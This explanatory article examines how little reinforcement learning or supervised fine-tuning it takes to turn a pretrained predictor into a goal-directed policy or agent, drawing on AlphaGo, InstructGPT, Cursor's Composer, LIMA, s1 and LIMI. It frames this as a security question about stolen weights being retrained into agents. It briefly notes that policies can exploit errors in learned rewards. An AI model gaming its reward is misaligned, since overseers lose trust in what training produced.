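# How little reinforcement learning turns a pretrained predictor into a goal-directed policy

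## What separates a predictor from a goal-directed policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs and making similar outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually apply it after pretraining, which typically takes most of the training effort. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is only a predictor, because it outputs a probability or a likely continuation rather than an action chosen for its effect. Several well-known experiments made such a predictor act toward an outcome with a small fraction of the original training effort. How small that fraction can be depends on what one counts and on what the predictor could already do.

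How hard it is to turn a predictor into a goal-directed policy matters for security because anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can keep training it. A developer who relies on a system being harmless because it only predicts is relying on that conversion being hard. Critics of one such system, LawZero's Scientist AI, have objected that the conversion would be too easy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recalled this objection when he interviewed the system's designer, Yoshua Bengio.

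### One network, first as predictor and then as player

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human professional at Go on a full-sized board. One of its neural networks predicted a strong human player's next move. The team trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting its weights to raise the probability it gave to the move the human had made. On positions held back from training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time.

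Training a network to predict an expert's moves in a game is a small-scale version of pretraining. The network outputs a probability for every legal move, and its training loss depends only on how well it predicts the expert's move. A move that loses the game therefore counts as correct if the expert played it.

The same network can play by drawing a move from its probabilities and putting a stone there. It then serves as a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, without any change to its weights. A language model can serve as a policy in the same way. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats the prompt as the observation and the response as the action.

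There are two common ways to train such a network further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train it on prediction, but with examples of the desired output, such as the games of a few top Go professionals or, for a language model, questions paired with good answers. RL trains it to earn reward instead. Silver and colleagues used RL to train a Go network with the aim of "winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". They copied the predictor's weights into a second network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They then adjusted the weights to make the moves of won games more probable and the moves of lost games less so.

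AlphaGo's RL network won more than 80% of its games against the original predictor. Without any lookahead, it also won 85% against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. But when AlphaGo searched ahead through possible continuations, the original predictor's suggestions guided the search better than the RL network's. The team guessed that this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best.

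In Go, the rules determine the reward. For language models, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model fitted to people's preferences scores each response. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests.

### Why good predictions can make bad actions

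A perfect predictor of experts often won't play like an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's games, without access to what the expert knew, correctly predicts that a prize follows whichever box the expert opens. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, so it predicts the prize with certainty and is wrong half the time.

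*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a second fault in predictors used as agents. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond go on to play two more and win, while half of those who open with a heart win, so two thirds of all winners opened with a heart. A perfect predictor, asked for a winner's first move, therefore favours the heart, even though playing three diamonds always wins.

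Training the model on its own play fixes this problem. After the first conditioning on winning, the model opens with a diamond one time in three, and when it does, it always follows with two more. Repeatedly retraining it on the games it wins raises the share of diamond openings to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that in finite games of this kind the loop converges on an optimal policy, provided the starting model gives every action some probability. This loop of acting, keeping what earned the reward, and training on it is a simple form of RL.

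A small experiment separates what prediction contributed from what the later training contributed. A player must set 15 switches to match a secret code, in which ten digits stay the same from game to game and five vary. A small network that had learned from experts who knew the code opened the lock in 16.3% of games. Fine-tuning on its own attempts raised that only to 17.1%, though a measure of the false inference from its own actions fell by a factor of eight. A network that learned from random play alone, for as many training steps as the other two stages combined, opened the lock in 0.05% of games, so almost all the skill came from the predictor. Because these are toy games with tiny networks, the result shows a mechanism more than it shows how large the effect would be in large models.

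### How far a reward moves the predictor

For large models there is a formula that does give quantities. Developers who apply RL to a language model often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, base model)

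KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the new probability of each output divided by its old probability, and average over the outputs of the new policy. The number β sets the price of moving. (The starting model is often one that has already been through SFT; the mathematics is the same.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed what the best possible policy under this objective looks like:

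new probability = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and this target. A divergence is never negative, so the target scores highest.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the new policy is the posterior. On this reading, RL with a penalty reweights the things the predictor might already have done by how well each one scores, rather than building a policy from scratch.

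Take a Go problem in which exactly one move saves a group of stones, and suppose that the predictor gives this move 2%, because most players miss it. The reward is 1 for that move and 0 for any other, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is e⁵, or about 148. The saving move gets a weight of 0.02 × 148, or about 2.97; the other moves keep their combined 0.98. Divide 2.97 by the total of 3.95 and the new probability is 75%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives closed formulas for rewards of this yes-or-no kind, and they put the divergence at 2.39 nats, or 3.44 bits. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

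If the predictor instead gives the saving move one chance in a billion, the same reward and β still multiply that chance by 148, but this raises it to only about one in seven million. In theory, lowering β to about 0.046 would weaken the penalty enough to bring the move back to 75%, at a divergence of about 15 nats from the predictor. But RL learns from attempts that the model makes. A hundred attempts would include the 2% move about twice, whereas the one-in-a-billion move would take a billion attempts on average to appear once, and until it appears there is no success to reinforce. The starting predictor therefore matters, because RL needs less training when the predictor already does the right thing occasionally.

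This is more severe in long tasks. The same equivalence holds for whole sequences of states and actions, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, and a sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If saving the group takes ten correct moves against forced replies, and the predictor gives each of them 60%, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.6%. With β at 0.2, the reward raises it to 47%. For twenty such moves, the reward raises the probability only to about 0.5%.

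Real training matches the formula only roughly. Korbak and colleagues called their account preliminary because it did not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. Dymetman raised a more serious objection, that the formula describes the best conceivable policy, which a real network may be unable to represent. In his toy example, nine of 27 possible sequences were correct, and the policy was too simple to reproduce the ideal mixture. As he weakened the penalty, the policy put 97% of its probability on one correct sequence and very little on the other eight.

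Some developers have also dropped the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several efforts that report better results with β at zero. The objective then contains no reference to the base model, though training still starts from its weights. Dropping the penalty may matter less than it seems, because according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the base model. So the formula is best treated as an idealised benchmark rather than an exact description of every training run.

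### What "little" can mean

A claim that a small amount of training made the difference can rest on at least five measures of training. The most direct is compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations or hours of AI chip time (GPU-hours) that the extra training used, usually given as a share of pretraining. The number of examples is easier to report but also easier to misread, because an example is one demonstration in SFT and one problem in RL. The model may attempt each RL problem thousands of times, so a run on a handful of problems can still use a lot of compute.

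One can also count the parameters that training changed. Some methods adjust every weight in the model, while others freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which is a tiny fraction of the whole. Another option is to compare outputs by counting how often in a text the trained model picks a different word than the base model would. KL divergence is more sensitive because it also reflects shifts in probability that leave the top choice unchanged. It adds up over the words of a response, so per-word and per-response figures aren't directly comparable.

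One of these counts can be small while another is large. In the Go problem, the reward changes only one move, a divergence of 3.4 bits, but that change may decide the game, and training might alter every weight in the network to produce it. A small divergence is also weak evidence of how much compute it took to find the change.

Testing whether the ability was there beforehand requires another measure, pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts drawn from the model is correct. The average over a set of problems is the share that the model can solve within k tries. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts at a problem are correct. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and pass@10 is about 0.94, because the chance of ten failures in a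 row is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 0.06. Researchers usually use a slightly different estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which calculates the fraction of all possible sets of ten from the 200 attempts that contain at least one success. It gives 0.95 here.

For the Go problem, pass@1 is 2% before training and 75% after. But before training, the predictor's pass@100 is already 87%, and its pass@200 is 98%. On this problem RL would have made an existing ability dependable, which researchers call elicitation. Pass@k is a weaker measure of ability at large k because lucky guesses become more likely. Someone choosing blindly among 300 legal moves has a pass@300 of 63%. Yue and colleagues note that mathematics problems with short answers carry the same risk, so they checked some of the reasoning by hand. A program that must pass a set of tests is much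 harder to guess.

### Ability, action and the pursuit of an outcome

When people say that RL turned a predictor "into an agent", they often combine three changes that can happen separately. The model may solve more problems, for example by finding the saving move more often. It may act over many steps, with each output changing the situation it faces next. And it may become goal-directed, choosing outputs for the outcomes they lead to and adjusting when circumstances change. AlphaGo's predictor could already act over many steps before it was rewarded for winning, since it could play a whole game of hundreds of moves.

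Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took care to measure the third apart from the first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with those abilities − random result)

Suppose a model is asked to build a tall tower. Random stacking gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness score is two thirds, because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random stacking. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, which is higher than a strong model that doesn't. Everitt and colleagues tested language models from early 2025 on tasks with blocks whose heights the models could measure only with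 some error. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job, although they could estimate a height well when that was the whole task. Those models are now old, but the distinction between ability and goal-directedness still holds, and a higher benchmark score could come from an improvement in either.

The score applies to a goal that someone gives the model, and it doesn't fully distinguish pursuing that goal from a well-trained habit. For example, training selected the moves of AlphaGo's network after RL because they led to wins, yet the network produces each move in a single pass, without comparing outcomes. If the scoring rule changed, the network would keep choosing the same moves until it was retrained. A search that plays candidate moves out to the end of the game and scores the results would adapt immediately,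 even if a plain predictor proposed the moves.

The goal-directed part of a system can sit outside the network, in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and turns its answers into actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a language model trained only to match human writing is not goal-directed, and that developers typically add this property through instruction tuning and RLHF. But the paper notes that a scaffold can also get goal-directed behaviour from the untuned model, by writing the goal into the prompt and taking as the next action whatever a person with that goal would probably have written.

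## Reinforcement learning's share of training compute: InstructGPT and Composer

In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large predictor, to follow instructions, and the RL stage used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. In 2026, the software company Cursor turned another developer's model into a coding agent. This further training used about three times as much compute as the original model's training. The comparison is limited because the two companies started from very different models and wanted different things from them.

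### InstructGPT

GPT-3 is a 175-billion-parameter model that predicts how text continues, so when given a request, it may carry it out or write more requests like it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to do what the user asked. They built the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three steps.

About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI used some 13,000 of these prompts for SFT. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A separate 6-billion-parameter network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In the RL step, the policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and the reward model scored its responses. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model.

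Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, which requires no additional training, reduced InstructGPT's win rate to 71%. In the best-known result, the contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

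The small model probably did not contain more knowledge than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. The training mainly made the model more likely to attempt the task, and a model that doesn't attempt it loses the comparison however much knowledge it contains.

Ouyang and colleagues gave the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, SFT took 4.9 and the RL step took 60:

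SFT: 4.9 / 3,640 = 0.13% of pretraining

RL: 60 / 3,640 = 1.6% of pretraining

The 1.6% slightly overstates the compute used for RL itself, because the team mixed ordinary pretraining updates into this step after RL alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests. In most other ways the ratios are too low. They cover the training of the final model but not failed or exploratory runs, and the paper's checklist confirms that it doesn't report total compute. The paper also gives no separate figure for the reward model. The ratios leave out human labour too. People read and ranked between 132,000 and 297,000 responses, and OpenAI didn't publish what it paid for this work.

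The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. These models did worse on OpenAI customers' requests than the one trained on 13,000 prompts with contractors' demonstrations. The team thought this was partly because the public collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

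InstructGPT was also a very limited kind of agent. Each training episode consisted of one prompt, one response and a reward, so the model never had to act, see what had changed and act again. The 1.6% is therefore the compute it took to make a capable predictor answer helpfully, which is a much smaller change than teaching it to carry out a long task.

### How the share grew after 2022

The proportions stayed roughly the same for the next two years. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all later training, including RL. Epoch AI says this changed around September 2024. Developers had by then learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and tripling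 post-training compute now improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, tripling it adds about 2% to total training compute, whereas tripling pretraining adds about 200%.

Post-training's share of total spending can grow because pretraining gets cheaper, even if spending on post-training stays the same. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Post-training would then rise from 1% of the total to 9%.

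Spending on post-training also grew. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining would match it in eight months, so Epoch expected the pace to last little more than a year. Epoch also argued that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The article gives no figure for RL's share of GPT-5's training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes RL compute as still a small fraction of the total training cost for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3.

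Some other developers scaled up post-training more slowly. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that the ratio for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was under 5%. By contrast, they reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. These are analysts' estimates, and post-training includes SFT, so RL's share would be lower.

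### Composer

Cursor sells an AI code editor. Its Composer models are agents that read and edit files, run commands and search a codebase until they finish a programming task. Cursor built them from models it didn't pretrain, so Composer is the closest legal parallel to someone stealing a model's weights to turn the model into an agent.

Cursor would not say what model the first Composer, from late 2025, was built on. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when a Cursor researcher was asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned open model, he or she replied only that the team's main focus was RL. For the next version, Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up RL more than 20-fold. The base model was the same, according to the agency Digital Applied, and post-training took more compute than that model's pretraining.

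Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote, in a post quoted by Dataconomy, that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%. If the compute behind Kimi K2.5 is one unit, Cursor added about three units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5.

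Not all of this was RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi on a large body of text, most of it code. This stage was still next-token prediction, apart from a short SFT phase at the end. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described the stage as almost pretraining scale on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor's percentages don't separate this stage from RL, but if it took as much compute as training Kimi did, RL would account for half of Composer 2's total.

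In the RL stage, the model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, with tools equivalent to those in the product. An attempt could take many actions, and the model saw the result of each before choosing the next. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. When an attempt exceeded the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The final reward also applied to these summaries, so the model learned to write ones that helped it finish the task.

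Although this run used a lot of compute, each step changed the weights only slightly. The team had to send updated weights to computers around the world after every training step, and the changes compressed to a few gigabytes, for a model of about a terabyte.

The table gives the models' scores, in per cent, on two public tests of programming agents. The scores for Kimi K2.5 are those Cursor obtained with its own software.

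| Model | Starting point | Cursor's added training | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Undisclosed | RL, amount undisclosed | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | Over 20 times as much RL | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | None | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | About 3 times the base's compute | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | About 5.7 times the base's compute | 69.3 | 79.8 |

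Composer 1.5 and the unmodified Kimi K2.5 have almost the same scores on both tests. On these measures, Cursor could have gained about as much by switching to Kimi as it did by multiplying its RL by 20. (On CursorBench, the company's own test, which it draws from its engineers' real coding sessions, Composer 1.5 did better, with 44.2% against Kimi's 36.0%.)

The Kimi row also complicates the comparison with InstructGPT. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor calls its base model, solves 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Multilingual, so it was already a working coding agent and not a predictor in the sense that GPT-3 was. Cursor therefore used its three units of compute to improve an agent, especially at Cursor's own kind of work. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, 25 points above Kimi. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it is less than a point ahead of the 73.0% that Moonshot reports for Kimi.

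### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL yields little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, every token (a word or piece of a word) gives the model a prediction to correct. In RL, the model may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt, as Cursor reports for Composer 2.5, before it gets a single reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. For a model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts, like the predictor in the earlier Go problem, the average is 0.14 bits.

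A model that nearly always succeeds learns just as little from a reward. When Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training tasks, Cursor selected and generated harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

Cursor also found a way to train the model more effectively on each attempt. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, the final reward will hardly reflect the mistake. So the team inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model a detailed correction where it went wrong, in addition to the reward for the whole attempt.

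But bits are a crude measure of how useful training is. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while a reward bears directly on the result the developer wants. A strict ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain less than 80 kilobytes of information. That could be enough because GPT-3 could already write good responses and mostly had to learn which ones people prefer.

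Ord also tried to put a number on the inefficiency, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Epoch AI retraces the calculation. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to about 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL training, the score rose only from about 33% to about 66%. On a logarithmic scale the second line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concluded that matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much RL. (Taken literally, the four percentages give a little over 4,000, so the figure is at best an order of magnitude.)

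Epoch replied that this is weak evidence. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on only a few points. The slopes also depend on the training method. In a comparison that Epoch cites, one RL method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, a widely used alternative, although at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch thinks methods have probably become considerably more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

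Epoch largely agreed with Ord that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money each time the model runs. RL's share of training compute doesn't include this cost. Epoch expects the burden to be temporary, because the price of reaching any fixed level of ability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year.

### What a large budget is evidence of

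A company that wants the best model will keep adding RL as long as doing so improves the model more than spending the same money elsewhere would. Its final RL budget therefore shows that the last round of spending seemed worthwhile, but not how much RL the company needed to get a useful agent at all.

Composer's first two versions give some idea of how quickly the returns to RL compute diminish. Composer 1 used less than 5% of Composer 1.5's RL compute but reached about 85% of its score on both public tests and on CursorBench. Cursor didn't disclose the base model, so outsiders can't tell how much of that 85% was there before any RL. The remaining problems are presumably harder, so the last few points may matter disproportionately to a customer.

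Cassano described a similar pattern within a single run. At first the model "becomes very good very quickly", and after that further improvement takes a lot of compute. He suggested that a pretrained model has learned from text by both experts and beginners and has to work out which to imitate, and that a little RL is enough to make it imitate the experts. He presented this as a personal theory without evidence, but it fits InstructGPT, where the low-compute stage changed how the model used its knowledge far more than the knowledge itself.

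Cursor's researchers argue that the compute-heavy RL phase does more than this. During RL training, Composer 2's average score rose, and so did its best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts at each task. They take this as a sign that RL brought new solutions within the model's reach as well as making it choose known ones more often. But a rise in the best-of-K score is strong evidence against elicitation only if K is large. In the earlier Go problem, raising the probability of the saving move from 2% to 75% would lift the chance of finding it within eight attempts from 15% to nearly 100%, without adding any new ability.

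Epoch nevertheless holds that scaling up RL has let models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, no matter how much extra thinking they did. It points to many of the tasks used by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. If that is right, a small RL budget limits what an agent can do, and RL compute equal to 1.6% of pretraining compute is unlikely to be enough to train an agent for long, difficult projects.

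The ceiling also depends on the predictor. In a smaller experiment for the Composer 2 report, Cursor's team continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on code for three different lengths of time. They then gave each version the same brief SFT and the same amount of RL. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned afterwards. Cursor's plans are consistent with this. After putting 85% of Composer 2.5's compute into additional training and RL, the company began pretraining a much larger model of its own with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

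## Fine-tuning on a thousand demonstrations or fewer: LIMA, s1 and LIMI

A developer can also change a predictor's behaviour through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without any reward. Three models trained this way became well known for how few examples they needed. LIMA, a chatbot from 2023, learned from 1,000 examples. In 2025, s1 learned to reason at length from 1,000 examples, and LIMI improved as an agent after training on recordings of 78 work sessions. Only LIMA started from a base model, and the other two learned from demonstrations written largely by stronger models.

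### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base version of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with good responses. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, adapted 50 from a public collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in the voice of a helpful assistant. The set contained about 750,000 tokens. They kept a version of the model from between its fifth and tenth passes through the data, so the model had trained on fewer than 8 million tokens, counting repeats.

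Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. In 43% of cases they judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65% at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's training set contained only single exchanges, and in live conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 sample dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46.

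Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their term for the later training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write the answer a good assistant would give, along with many other kinds of text, so a small set of examples should be enough to teach it which kind to produce.

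The team's other experiments fitted this idea. When they trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as much data from Stack Exchange, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat, but filtering the data for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. They acknowledged that good examples take a lot of effort to write and that LIMA was less robust than commercial chatbots.

### Style settles quickly, but accuracy doesn't

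The hypothesis did less well when researchers measured correct answers instead of preferences. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied the score by the same factor. (This can't go on forever, because no score can exceed 100%.)

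They also found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands.

One of their comparisons casts doubt on the way Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, while the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose the LIMA-trained model's on 84% of the problems and the more accurate model's on fewer than 1%. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so a preference test isn't always this misleading, but it can miss large differences in ability when the weaker model's answers have a pleasant style.

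Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results rule out the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. They are weaker evidence that the later examples taught new abilities, because drawing out abilities the model already had can raise accuracy too.

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity:

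C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that work, and the lengths of these are upper bounds on the minimum.

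Some were tiny. On GSM8K, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long. A 3-billion-parameter base model, SmolLM3, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. After SmolLM3's developers had put it through post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. (That post-training included GSM8K's own practice problems, which may explain part of the change.)

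On this account, the two sides were measuring different things. A small amount of information can make a base model perform well, but it can take far more for the model to reach its best performance.

### s1 and LIMO

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to long reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write its reasoning and an answer for each. After removing badly formatted examples and questions that two Qwen models could solve, they selected 1,000 that were difficult and covered 50 fields. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours.

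The model's score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME rose from 8 correct answers to 15. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and its score on a test of PhD-level science rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The team then raised the AIME result to 17 without further training, by using software that inserted the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, so that it continued.

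Selection seemed to matter more than quantity. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and led to 16 correct AIME answers, while training on 1,000 random examples led to 11. These comparisons are imprecise because there are so few problems. The 95% confidence interval for the full set's score relative to the selected thousand runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from fine-tuning the same starting model on 817 examples, with its AIME score rising from 16.5% to 57.1%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the starting model at 26.7%, so about ten points of that rise depend on how one runs the test.

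Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data included less mathematical text, of lower quality. After fine-tuning, it scored only 10.0% on AIME. This is good evidence that the examples drew on mathematics the newer model had already learned. The two models' chat training also differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

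Muennighoff and colleagues likewise suggested that the ability to reason was already in their model and that fine-tuning "just activates it". But both teams started from models already trained to follow instructions, so their experiments can't show how well a thousand examples would work on a pure predictor.

A thousand examples are also not always enough to bring a model close to its best performance. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained smaller instruction-tuned models on between 1,000 and 500,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL. Scores on science and general reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew, even when the team chose the examples at random. They presented this result as contrary to the "less is more" view.

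*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. Doubling a mixed-quality training set barely changed the average score and lowered math accuracy by almost five points, while adding just 0.4% more examples of high quality improved the average. More data appears to help as long as the added examples are good.

### LIMI and the 78 sessions

Examples for training an agent have to show actions as well as text. For *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recorded complete sessions of software development and research, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and the user's feedback. Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students worked through the tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, repeating each task until it succeeded. The recordings averaged 42,400 tokens, so the 78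 sessions contain more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The team used them to fine-tune GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of agents on long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised it only to 47.8%. The paper's headline improvement of 53.7% is the relative difference between the two fine-tuned models' scores, which are about 26 percentage points apart.

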